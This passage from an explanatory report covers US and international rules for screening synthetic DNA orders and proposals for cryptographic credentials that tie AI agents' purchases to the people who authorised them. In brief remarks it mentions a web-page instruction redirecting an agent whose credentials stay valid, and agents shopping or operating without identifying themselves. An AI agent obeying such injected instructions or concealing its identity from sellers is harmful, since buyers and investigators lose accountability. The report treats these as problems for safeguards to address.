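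IGSC's members follow a stricter policy for the most sensitive orders. Epstein and colleagues report that, under the consortium's 2024 protocol, members do not supply DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers unless they identify the end users and demonstrate their compliance. In Keller's case, the provider would learn her name before shipping anything. This industry policy does more to pass the buyer's identity along an order chain than any other rule covered so far.

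### The policy of 5 November 2026

The government first gave its advice some force in 2024, by using its power as the main funder of research. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes a new requirement that laboratories with federal life-sciences funding buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers could vouch for their own compliance. In May 2025, a few days after the first requirements were due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

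After 18 months, the White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026. It keeps the link to federal funding, but suppliers will no longer be able to qualify just by declaring that they comply.

HHS and the Department of Agriculture will keep a public list of "Adherent Suppliers", according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains research staff. Once the requirement takes effect, anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding under the policy, directly or through another institution, must buy from a supplier on the list. Buyers will therefore have to check their suppliers, in addition to the checks described so far, most of which suppliers make on buyers.

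To get on the list, a supplier has to send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA, to a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a U.S. government agency. NIST will write the screening standards and maintain the official list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also test the screeners and the suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit. Such testing may be the policy's most valuable change, because past tests have found gaps in suppliers' screening.

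Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep screening records and customer interactions for at least eight years. In Keller's case, the sellers would still have records of her purchase after five years. Her gift to a colleague might still go unrecorded, because the eight-year duty applies to suppliers.

The policy also creates a second route for reports. Suppliers must report concerns they can't resolve, and verified screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Investigators therefore wouldn't depend entirely on the seller to notice and report a problem with these orders. NIST is to standardize how and when companies report.

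Benchtop synthesizers need different treatment because they remove the DNA seller from the order chain. A laboratory that owns one can design a sequence and start making it the same day without placing an order. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. NSTM-6 also requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, though it allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. An outside organization would normally see the sequence before the machine makes it, much as a provider would.

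A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years. Compliance also affects payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have good reason to send all DNA purchases through one office. That should make orders easier to trace to the university, but the office would need to record which scientist requested each one. Otherwise, the supplier might know only the purchasing manager.

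*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, gives the phase-in period for the requirements as 340 days, which ends around 11 October 2027. Once fully in force, the policy will also supersede the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance.

| | 2023 guidance | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Condition of federal research funding | Condition of federal research funding, with specified penalties |
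| How suppliers show that they comply | No formal procedure | They vouch for themselves | They use a NIST-verified screener, and NIST tests them |
| Shortest time to keep records | 3 years, or longer if practical | 3 years | 8 years |

### What the policy asks of resellers

In its 2024 framework, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) wrote that providers and makers of benchtop machines should ensure that everyone followed the framework when a "third-party vendor or other intermediary" was involved. A provider that sold through a reseller therefore remained responsible for the reseller's compliance.

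NSTM-6 lets the companies share the duties. According to CITI Program, providers, manufacturers and third-party vendors must satisfy the requirements for Adherent Suppliers "individually or jointly", depending on their role. The requirements include sending orders to a verified screener, verifying customers, reporting flagged orders and keeping records. This most naturally means that someone in the chain must perform each duty, but not every company must perform all of them.

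If Keller has a federal grant, her order has to meet these requirements even though she buys through a reseller. The provider might arrange the sequence screening, since it has to read the sequence anyway, while the reseller verifies Keller, whom it already knows. Keller would then not have to provide the same documents twice, and the reseller could keep its customer list private.

The drawback is that one company would then have the record of what Keller ordered and the other would have the record of who she is. An investigator could easily connect the two records if both companies used the same order number, but it would be harder if they didn't. The wording "individually or jointly" leaves it unclear whether the provider has to learn Keller's name. NIST's standards for verifying customers may settle that question, which could matter as much for tracing orders as the longer retention period.

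### Buyers without federal money

NSTM-6 binds people and institutions that take federal research money. It doesn't cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals who buy DNA with their own money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. The president's May 2025 order aimed to extend screening to such work, but the new policy says only that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". NTI notes that there is no means of enforcing this.

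The effect could still spread beyond federal grantees, because a supplier that serves both universities and private companies may find it simpler to screen all its customers. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom 王 quotes, hopes the policy will push companies to do so. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and the policy doesn't require it to be on the list.

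Much also depends on NIST, which has less than a year to write the standards, verify the screeners and test the suppliers. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubts that NIST has enough money to do all this that quickly. If NIST falls behind, suppliers may have few verified screeners to use when the buying rule takes effect.

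Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the requirements for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but does not require them to. A later administration could also revise the whole policy, because it rests on presidential authority and not on an act of Congress.

### Two bills in Congress, and rules abroad

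Congress could remove the distinction between federal and private money. Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, an opinion piece in favour of such laws, says the bill would require screening by every provider that sells to US customers. The bill would also set up audits and adversarial testing, and order a review of the government's biosecurity powers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes it as the first bipartisan bill to require private-sector screening.

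H.R. 10197 is a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives. NTI sees strengths in both bills and recommends that their sponsors combine them into a law covering every provider, reseller and maker of benchtop machines that sells to American or foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years, while NIST would test the screeners. Because the law would name resellers, they would have their own duties regardless of who the buyer was.

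Neither bill is likely to pass in its present form. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, so the sponsors would have to introduce both again.

The European Commission proposed its own law, the EU Biotech Act, in December 2025. It would require all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen orders, regardless of who funds the customer. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. The Act would penalize sellers, whereas NSTM-6 mainly penalizes buyers who use the wrong seller.

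The United Kingdom has relied on voluntary guidance since October 2024. The guidance applies to users and providers, including resellers, and resembles the American advice of 2023. Under it, providers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask customers to update their information every 18 months. Providers and users should both keep records of orders and transfers of sequences of concern for at least three years. Mehta and Hopkins note that the British guidance has no enforcement mechanism comparable to the American funding condition.

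| Measure | Whom it would bind or advise | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-6 | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want to sell to them | In force in stages until October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | All providers selling to US customers | Bill before the Senate |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses making or selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposal |
| UK guidance | Users and providers, including resellers | Voluntary |

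A country's rules matter beyond its borders because DNA is easy to ship. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers make 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. A screening rule for the whole US market would also apply to foreign companies that sell there, so Mehta and Hopkins think it could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. That estimate assumes that companies would apply the same checks to at least some of their other customers.

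Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening mechanisms that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. A public list of verified suppliers would save buyers from guessing which providers screen, and investigators from guessing what records to expect.

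### An open letter, and the case against more rules

On 3 June 2026, five months before NSTM-6, an open letter called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), from a biotechnology news magazine, lists life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials among the signatories. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from a think tank that helped organize the letter, also lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American synthetic DNA manufacturers.

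Companies rarely ask for rules that will cost them money, and their support suggests they consider the rules workable. But a company that already screens also has a commercial reason to want its competitors to do the same. NTI reports that the introduction to NSTM-6 acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards.

Most complaints about cost concern the staff who review orders. Screening software flags some harmless sequences by mistake, and a trained person has to check them. Suppose that one order in 50 needs a review and each review costs $100. That averages $2 per order, which adds 1% to a $200 order but 10% to a $20 one. These figures are invented, but companies described the same problem to HHS in 2020. Epstein and colleagues explain that screening was taking up a growing share of the companies' costs because DNA kept getting cheaper while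 expert staff remained expensive.

Free software can help screen orders. SecureDNA compares orders with its database while both are encrypted, which protects trade secrets, and its designers aim to fully automate the process and minimize false alarms. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science offers a free, open-source tool. But someone still has to verify the customers. Esvelt expects the new policy to create a lot of extra work for universities' biosafety officers, who are often best placed to confirm that a project is genuine.

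Customers worry about access, because a start-up or an amateur biologist may lack the grant number and committee approval that a professor can easily produce. The 2010 guidance let companies vet such customers through references, but HHS rejected a suggestion that customers be able to appeal refusals, because companies already reserved the right to turn down orders for many reasons. ASPR's 2023 guide describes an amateur whose order raises a question. She gets her DNA after she sends the supplier a research plan, several published articles and a newspaper cutting about her part in a biology competition. A newcomer with no articles or cuttings might have had a harder time.

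Supporters of screening also take this concern seriously. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), which sets out the plans of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, includes two goals for 2030 that could conflict. The first is for more than 80% of companies that supply DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and the second is for genetic material to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get. Reusing a verified identity for later orders would help with both, as long as suppliers keep it up to date.

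Mehta and Hopkins, who favour mandatory rules, warn of regulatory capture, in which rules serve the established companies they are meant to control. A large supplier can spread the cost of a compliance department over many orders, while a small one may have to raise its prices or leave the market. Mehta and Hopkins recommend public NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small companies can buy screening instead of building their own.

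Rules that cover everyone would stop companies from undercutting rivals by skipping the checks, but they would also apply to small suppliers, which find compliance hardest. Using outside screening services and phasing the rules in would make compliance easier for them. Neither would answer Gronvall's broader objection that screening is only one of many safeguards and that governments should also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

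### When an AI agent places the order

None of the duties described here depends on whether a person or an AI agent places the order. ASPR's 2023 guide doesn't mention AI agents. The supplier duties that NTI and CITI Program list under NSTM-6 concern the sequence and the customer, as do the main requirements in S. 3741. Policymakers have thought about AI mostly as a way of designing sequences. NTI, for example, wants Congress to authorize NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences. Mehta and Hopkins mention AI agents as one reason screening has become more urgent, but not as a new kind of customer.

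The existing rules can cover many of these orders. If Keller's AI agent orders the gene through her university's account, she and the university are the customer, and the supplier should verify them as usual. The records ASPR recommends include a named contact, an organization, an address and a phone number, so the supplier should have someone to call.

The supplier can also check what the gene is for without relying on the AI agent, because much of the evidence on ASPR's list comes from someone else, such as the committee that approved the project or the official responsible for the university's registration.

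These rules are also likely to affect AI agents that order experiments from laboratories working for outside clients. OSTP's 2024 framework expressly covered cloud laboratories, which run experiments that clients submit online, and contract research organizations that could make their own DNA. When such a laboratory supplied DNA to a client, it had a provider's duties, whether a scientist or a model had designed the experiment. This approach is sensible for projects like OpenAI's with Ginkgo Bioworks because the duty falls on a company that can see both the sequence and the client.

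If Keller's AI agent orders the wrong gene, the supplier's file, like the bracket seller's, does not have to show what she told the agent to buy or whether she looked at the order before it went out. A question on the order form about who approved the final sequence would help, and would be just as useful when a student made the mistake.

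## Digital identities that link an AI agent to a person

Answers on an order form may be unreliable because the AI agent itself may be filling in the form. An agent credential gives the seller better evidence, because the person behind the order signs the credential before the agent starts buying. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) lists three things that an outsider such as a seller should be able to verify: that the buyer is an AI agent, that it is acting for a specific human, and that it has permission for what it is trying to do.

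Most of the technology needed for these identities already exists, and websites and apps use it to recognise one another. It works well when one AI agent deals directly with one seller. Long delegation chains are harder to handle, and physical goods are harder still because the firms that make them may do business by email.

### How a seller checks a credential

A digital signature is data that someone computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to confirm that the secret key's holder signed exactly that message. If someone alters the message, for example by changing $800 to $8,000, the check fails.

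For the bracket order, the process could go as follows:

1. An issuer verifies the purchasing manager's identity. The issuer could be her employer, a bank or a government. It signs a credential that links her name and job to her public key.
2. The manager signs a second credential for her AI agent, which has a pair of keys of its own. This credential contains the agent's public key and lists what it may buy, how much it may spend and when its permission expires.
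3. The AI agent signs the order with its own secret key and sends it to the sourcing service along with both credentials.
4. The service checks all three signatures, then compares the order with the limits and the expiry date.
5. The service checks that nobody has revoked either credential. The manager can revoke the agent's if it starts ordering the wrong things, and the issuer can revoke hers if she leaves the firm.

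Issuers often revoke a credential by adding it to a list that sellers check. A seller that checks the list once a day could accept an order almost a day after the manager cancelled her agent's permission. Issuers can avoid most of this delay by notifying sellers directly, or by making credentials expire so quickly that they rarely need to be revoked.

An expired credential can still serve as evidence. An investigator can check its signatures years later if the service kept a copy with the order and someone kept the old public keys and a record of when they were valid.

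*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for trusting an AI system's ID: nobody has altered it in transit, the author it names created it, it belongs to the system that presents it, and the recipient trusts the author. Signatures establish the first two. The agent's own signature on the order helps with the third, because someone who copies the ID can't use it without the agent's secret key.

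The last condition depends on the issuer, and cryptography can't make a careless issuer reliable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't carry out the checks it claimed to. A 2009 study found that the websites it certified were less trustworthy than the others. The firms that offered to set up shell companies without seeing a passport had the same weakness. If an issuer like that signed the manager's credential, every later signature would be valid, but the name could still be wrong.

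### Narrowing $5,000 to one purchase

The manager's AI agent may pass some of the work to other agents. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a design in which signed authority begins with a human, and each handover can narrow that authority but never widen it. An agent signs a new credential with tighter limits for the next agent instead of lending its own.

Suppose the manager gives her main AI agent $5,000 to equip a studio. The main agent asks a second agent to find brackets for no more than $800. The second agent chooses a supplier and asks a third agent to place one order.

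| Holder | Who signed its credential | Limits | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | The manager | Studio hardware, $5,000 in total, until the end of the month | The manager gave it this budget |
| Quoting agent | The main agent | Metal brackets, $800, until Friday | Its $800 comes from the manager's budget |
| Ordering agent | The quoting agent | One order of forty brackets from the sourcing service, at most $620, within the hour | This purchase is within limits that began with the manager |

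The ordering agent must present all three credentials, along with the manager's own credential from the issuer. With only the last of the three, it could prove that another piece of software had sent it, but not which person the order traces back to.

The sourcing service then checks that

$620 ≤ $800 ≤ $5,000

and that no credential expires later than the one above it. If the quoting agent had only $800 but signed for $900, the service would reject the order. Numbers and dates are easy to compare, but descriptions are not. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a review of the technology and its gaps, note that services have no shared vocabulary for permissions, so they can't automatically tell whether one is narrower than another. "Metal brackets" probably counts as "studio hardware", but software at another company might not know that.

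Spending can also exceed the limit when every link in the chain is valid. If the main agent signed seven credentials for $800 each, each would be well within the $5,000 limit, but together they would total $5,600. Seven sellers who saw one credential each would find nothing wrong, so someone has to keep a running total. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system in which the buyer's organisation sets money aside from the overall budget before each purchase, then issues a credential that works only once. The single-use credential also prevents the ordering agent from using it to buy the same brackets twice.

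None of this proves that the manager wanted forty brackets. She signed an authorisation for studio hardware, and software chose the rest. *Bounded Agents* explicitly leaves out whether an authorised action is the right one. Fernández-Fernández (2026) argues in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* that knowing who an agent is and who delegated to it isn't enough to show that a particular request was allowed. The seller, or somebody else, must compare the request itself with the rules.

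The manager could sign every order herself, which would give the service her approval of the exact drawing and quantity. However, NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who get too many requests click "allow" without reading them. If she did this, her signature would be weak evidence of what she wanted. It would be stronger evidence if the firm asked for it only when an order was large or unusual.

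### What the proposals identify

The research proposals share an aim but have different starting points. Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper starts with the running software and proposes an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, roughly a single chat session. Each instance would need its own ID because two copies of the same model can have different users and behave differently. The company that runs the model would issue the ID and attach information such as safety documents, past incidents and links to any agents that created the instance or were created by it. The ID would include the user's identity only where the stakes justified it.

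Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who has an AI agent make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps at different AI companies, and the phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its calls. When victims complain, investigators follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time.

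Chan and colleagues (2025) treat the link to a person as a separate component, which they call identity binding. They compare it to a licence plate, which connects a car to a driver through a registry without displaying the driver's name. An agent's ID can hold both this link and certificates about the agent's properties, such as which tools it can use. A seller might want the certificates to judge how likely something is to go wrong, and the link to trace the person if it does.

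South and colleagues start from the user's permission. They would extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards people already use when they let a calendar app read their appointments or log in to one website with an account from another. A sourcing service that already accepts such logins would therefore have less to build. The main change is that the service would identify the AI agent and its user separately, whereas an agent that logs in with the manager's password looks exactly like the manager.

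Other proposals use decentralised identifiers to avoid relying on a central login provider. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes these as identifiers that the owner creates from a public key and controls with the matching secret key. Each identifier leads to a document, often stored on a blockchain, that contains the owner's public keys. Ramil and colleagues argue that this suits AI agents because people can copy and delete agents too quickly for a central registrar to keep up, and because the companies involved may not trust any one registrar.

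A decentralised identifier shows that someone controls a key but not who that person is, so an issuer still has to check. Ramil and colleagues therefore add a signed delegation from a human, along with "fingerprints" of the model and its behaviour that could reveal whether someone had swapped the model. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having the agent check its operator's biometric data before it runs and using cryptographic proofs that the running program is the one its owner registered. These checks could help a seller who suspects software tampering, but they require a lot of extra infrastructure for a simple order, such as one for brackets.

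NIST wants to show companies how to use existing standards. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked for comments on a possible demonstration project. They asked, among other things, how an AI agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to link its actions to a human's authorisation. The first project would cover agents inside organisations, which have some control over them, and would exclude "external agents from untrusted sources". A sourcing service would probably put a new customer's AI agent in that category.

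According to Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session on 10 November, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and the demonstration project was still at the planning stage. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page uses "SI" for "Super Intelligence"), now invites comments on a rolling basis.

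The general principle also has broad agreement. Researchers, companies and government bodies from 13 countries contributed to a consensus on AI safety that Singapore organised in 2026, and its companion guidance on AI agents includes "traceable identity" among ten principles. Under this principle, each agent should have a unique, verifiable identifier and non-transferable credentials that are limited in scope and time. Other parties should be able to identify the agent before they deal with it, attribute its actions afterwards and stop it if it malfunctions.

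Under the guidance, companies that build agents create a way to issue credentials, companies that use agents manage the credentials and renew them when the model changes, and cloud platforms make sure that a stolen credential doesn't work elsewhere. The guidance also covers agents that keep running after the session in which someone authorised them. The organisation then needs to decide whether the agent's permission expires, passes to somebody else or requires a new approval. In the bracket example, the manager might leave the firm while her agent's credential still has three weeks and $4,000 remaining.

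### Three or four handovers down

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues concluded that no deployed protocol could prove cryptographically which human had authorised a specific action by an AI agent three or four handovers down a delegation chain. Their review drew on about 80 sources, including academic papers, draft standards and market reports.

Existing systems work well when a user gives an agent limited access directly, because the service can verify both the access and its limits. If the agent passes that access on to other agents, no widely used credential records the whole chain in a form that every service can verify. A service may also have no reason to trust the company that issued the first credential. When agents at three companies are involved, nothing ensures that the companies' logs agree or even use compatible formats.

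Many organisations don't yet give AI agents their own identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, a software company, in which only 21.9% of organisations did. Another 45.6% ran agents on shared keys, which are long passwords that programs use to connect to one another. If five agents share a key, even the first step of the chain is unclear, because the key doesn't identify which agent placed the order.

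A later paper, *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (August 2026), compares three more detailed designs for recording which company's agent delegated work to which. In two of them, only the company receiving the work has to sign the record, so someone who stole its key could falsely record that another company had delegated work to it. The third requires both companies to sign, which gives an investigator stronger evidence of the link between them.

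But these are still proposals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (September 2026) finds that researchers broadly agree on preserving the chain, narrowing permissions at each handover and leaving an audit record, but describes this as an intuition shared by a small number of early sources, not a settled consensus. Zhou and Zhang's survey of the latest research, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (November 2026), reports that the emerging industry standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other cover authentication between two parties and broad permissions, while finer controls come from separate research systems.

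Transaction Tokens, a specification for carrying a user's authorisation through a series of people and agents, is still work in progress, according to NIST's blog post. *Provable Authority* and Google's payment protocol both tie a signed authorisation to a specific transaction, which would help with the last link. The April finding still appears to hold, because none of this later work describes a deployed protocol that can prove who authorised an action after several handovers.

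### When the order becomes an email

If all of this worked perfectly for the bracket order, the sourcing service would receive the order with the complete chain of credentials, verify every signature and store the result. It could then identify the purchasing manager, her firm, the three AI agents and the limits on each. That is much better than an account name, and it would help if the order turned out to be for four thousand brackets.

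The service then emails a workshop the drawing, quantity, finish and delivery address, as it would for any other job. The workshop prints the drawing and later sends the metal to the plating shop with a paper delivery note. Neither the email nor the note includes anything from the credential. Two companies run by people have made a contract, and neither has any reason to ask about an AI agent.

There is little research on this point. Lin and colleagues illustrate their system with an AI agent that buys a laptop from a shop's AI agent. The example covers the request, the identity checks, the stock, the payment and the confirmation, and ends as the shop arranges delivery. It leaves out whoever makes or moves the laptop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) study agents that deal with other organisations.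 They find that a company has less control with every boundary its agents cross, and they name agent identity standards as one of the gaps. However, they concentrate on agents dealing with other agents, not with people.

The service could attach the credentials to its email. A copy of a digital signature can be verified just like the original, so the workshop could check it with free software. But the manager signed for a purchase from the sourcing service, and her signature can't show that the workshop's forty pieces of metal are for that purchase. The service would have to add a signed statement connecting the two orders, and the workshop would have to do the same for its order with the plating shop.

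The service may also prefer not to forward the credentials, because doing so would reveal its customer's name and willingness to pay $800.

A plain order number would be more likely to get passed down the whole chain. The service could put a random number on its email and keep a record of which credential the number belongs to. The workshop would copy the number onto the delivery note, and the plating shop would keep it with its record of that day's bath. If the coating turned out to be brittle, the plating shop could give the number to the service and ask it to warn the customer. The plating shop would learn nothing about the customer, and none of the firms would need new software. But this works only if each firm copies the number and the service is still in business with its records intact.

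A law or contract could also require the service to pass on the buyer's name, as the DNA industry's consortium requires of resellers of its most sensitive products. A credential would make the name more reliable but wouldn't oblige the service to share it.

The credential identifies the principal, who may not be the end user. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that someone with an ID can buy something and hand it to someone else, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor, and that this is difficult to prevent or track.

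### Privacy and a name held in escrow

Reliable identities also make it easier to watch people. Chan and colleagues compare an agent's ID to the cookies that let advertisers track people across the web. An AI agent that shops, books travel and answers messages for months under one ID would leave a detailed record of its user's life. Companies could use that record to rank users and unfairly refuse service to some of them. Hackers could steal the database that connects IDs to people, and governments could demand access to it. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and people with unpopular ideas.

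One response is selective disclosure, in which the holder of a credential reveals only the facts the other side needs. Commonly, the issuer signs a list of scrambled entries, one for each fact about the holder. The holder reveals some of the facts, and the seller checks that they match entries on the signed list but cannot read the rest.

Zero-knowledge proofs disclose even less, because they show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Lin and colleagues give the examples of proving that someone is over 18 or has passed a KYC check. An ordering agent could similarly prove that a $620 order was within its budget without revealing the budget. This should also appeal to businesses, because a seller who knew that a customer could pay $800 might quote more than $620.

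Otsuka and colleagues point out that a zero-knowledge proof hides what is in a credential but not that someone checked it, and a log of when and where these checks happened can reveal a lot. In their view, investigators need to connect events that must stay separate to protect privacy, and no current system resolves this conflict. For physical goods, the delivery address often identifies the buyer anyway.

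Selective disclosure can also leave a person injured by a product unable to trace the order, if the seller learns only that the buyer is a verified adult and nobody else keeps the buyer's name. A second response is to hold the name in escrow. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could keep the user's identity and reveal it, or act on it, when there is a good reason. Internet providers already do something similar when they identify a customer for a criminal investigation.

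In the bracket order, the AI agent would present a credential with a reference number instead of the manager's name. The service would keep the number, and only the intermediary could connect it to her. If each order had a new number, sellers couldn't compare their records to build a profile of her purchases. The intermediary could forward the warning about the brittle coating without telling anyone who she was, but it would need to give the police her name if there were a crime.

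This moves the difficulty to the intermediary, which would hold a database that hackers and overreaching governments would want. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name and under what conditions. These rules matter more than the cryptography, because an intermediary that released names to any business with a complaint would not protect privacy, and one that always insisted on a court order would be of little use to a plating shop trying to send a safety warning. The intermediary would probably need different rules for forwarding a message than for revealing a name.

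### People without a credential

A strict rule could also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Some users run AI agents on their own computers, without a company that could issue an ID. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that such users might lose access to services or have to switch to a commercial provider. They suggested an automated system modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for website owners to get the certificates that browsers check.

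Otsuka and colleagues are more pessimistic. Large companies have staff and software to manage credentials, while hobbyists and small organisations often don't, so a rule that blocks agents without credentials would select for resources instead of trustworthiness. The researchers also expect the people it blocks to carry on through channels with no logs or controls. Lowering the standard would readmit these people but weaken security, and the researchers see no solution that avoids both problems.

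The most promising compromise is to require strong credentials only when the risk justifies it. Otsuka and colleagues recommend research on such a tiered system, and Chan and colleagues would focus on large payments and on services that contact humans. They think agents without IDs should still be able to use services, perhaps with limits on how much they can do. A seller of synthetic DNA might then require a credential, while a seller of forty brackets could accept a card payment as it does now. A hobbyist could still buy brackets, but the seller might limit the quantity.

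### Stolen, shared and rented credentials

Users commonly share their passwords with their AI agents, according to NIST, which objects that this makes it impossible to tell the person's actions from the agent's. Companies often give agents access through keys that never expire and work for anyone who has them. NIST notes that these keys often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs.

If an agent must sign every request with its own secret key, a thief who copies only the credential can't use it. Tight limits on the credential reduce the damage even if the thief also gets the key. In the bracket example, someone who stole everything the ordering agent had could buy at most $620 worth of brackets, from one supplier, within an hour.

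A malicious instruction on a web page can redirect an AI agent without anyone stealing its credentials. The credentials remain valid, so every check passes. Otsuka and colleagues also point out that someone can run hundreds of copies of an agent under the same identity. Tying a credential to specific hardware makes copying more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

Lending and renting IDs are harder to stop because the rightful owner agrees to it. Chan and colleagues expect some owners to hesitate, since a borrower's misconduct would damage the reputation attached to the ID. That risk might deter a business that depends on its good name, but it would matter less to someone who planned to use the ID once.

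The name from a credential is therefore a useful starting point for an investigation, but it isn't enough to conclude one. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the money or expertise to defend themselves, and they recommend that an ID never be the only evidence. In the brackets case, an investigator could compare the credential with the payment, the delivery address and the logs of the company that runs the AI model. If the credential identifies the manager but the parts went to an address her firm has never used, she may be the victim.

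### AI agents that carry no credential

An agent credential helps only if the agent presents it. An operator who wants to stay anonymous, like the one behind the AI agent MJ Rathbun, has no reason to attach one. NIST says companies may struggle to tell a consumer's AI agent from a human, especially if the agent logs in as the user. A seller can't demand a credential from every AI agent if it doesn't know which customers are AI agents.

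Chan and colleagues suggest making credentials attractive. A service could offer agents that identify themselves a faster and more reliable way to order, and place tighter limits on everyone else. It could also use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from software, although Chan and colleagues regard these as a stopgap because software keeps getting better at solving them. In their 2025 paper, they warned that time was short because agents would need special channels less once they could use ordinary websites well. AI agents such as OpenAI's Dots already browse and buy for their users.

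The incentive could still work for business customers. A firm that orders parts every week would benefit from a credential that stopped its AI agent from overspending and proved afterwards what the agent had permission to buy. The sourcing service would get a customer who couldn't easily disown an order. For other customers, the service would have the same evidence it has today: an account, a payment and a delivery address.

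## What sellers see when an AI agent pays

Payment companies are trying to give sellers more information than an account, a payment and a delivery address. Existing systems assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, according to the documentation for AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol. When software does the buying, a seller can't be sure that the user authorised the purchase, that the order reflects what the user wanted, or who is accountable if it goes wrong. Google, Visa, Mastercard and Stripe have all published schemes that deal with some of these problems. Amazon has gone to court over an AI agent that it accuses of shopping without identifying itself as an agent.

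### Forty brackets under Google's protocol

The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on signed credentials called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the AI agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers paying for it. *Agents of Commerce* describes an earlier design with three mandates, one each for the user's rules, the cart and the payment.

Suppose the purchasing manager wants her AI agent to order forty brackets for up to $800 while she is in meetings. The agent drafts both mandates from its understanding of her request, but it can't approve them. It has to send them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software with no AI model, where the manager reads the terms and signs. At this stage the mandates are "open", meaning they set limits without specifying a particular sale. They contain the agent's public key, and AP2 recommends that they expire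 as soon as the task allows.

The agent then sends the drawing to the sourcing service. The service prepares and signs a checkout, the equivalent of a full shopping cart, for forty brackets at $620. The agent uses its own key to sign a "closed" pair of mandates for this checkout only. Both mandates contain a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the checkout. If somebody changed the quantity from forty to four hundred, the hash would no longer match.

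Next, the agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which could be the manager's bank or a digital wallet, and sometimes to the card network. They check the payment against her limits, and the agent receives a payment credential for the purchase, which it sends to the sourcing service with the checkout mandate. The service confirms that the checkout is the one it signed and that it meets the manager's conditions. Its payment processor collects the money, and the agent gets one receipt for the order and another for the payment.

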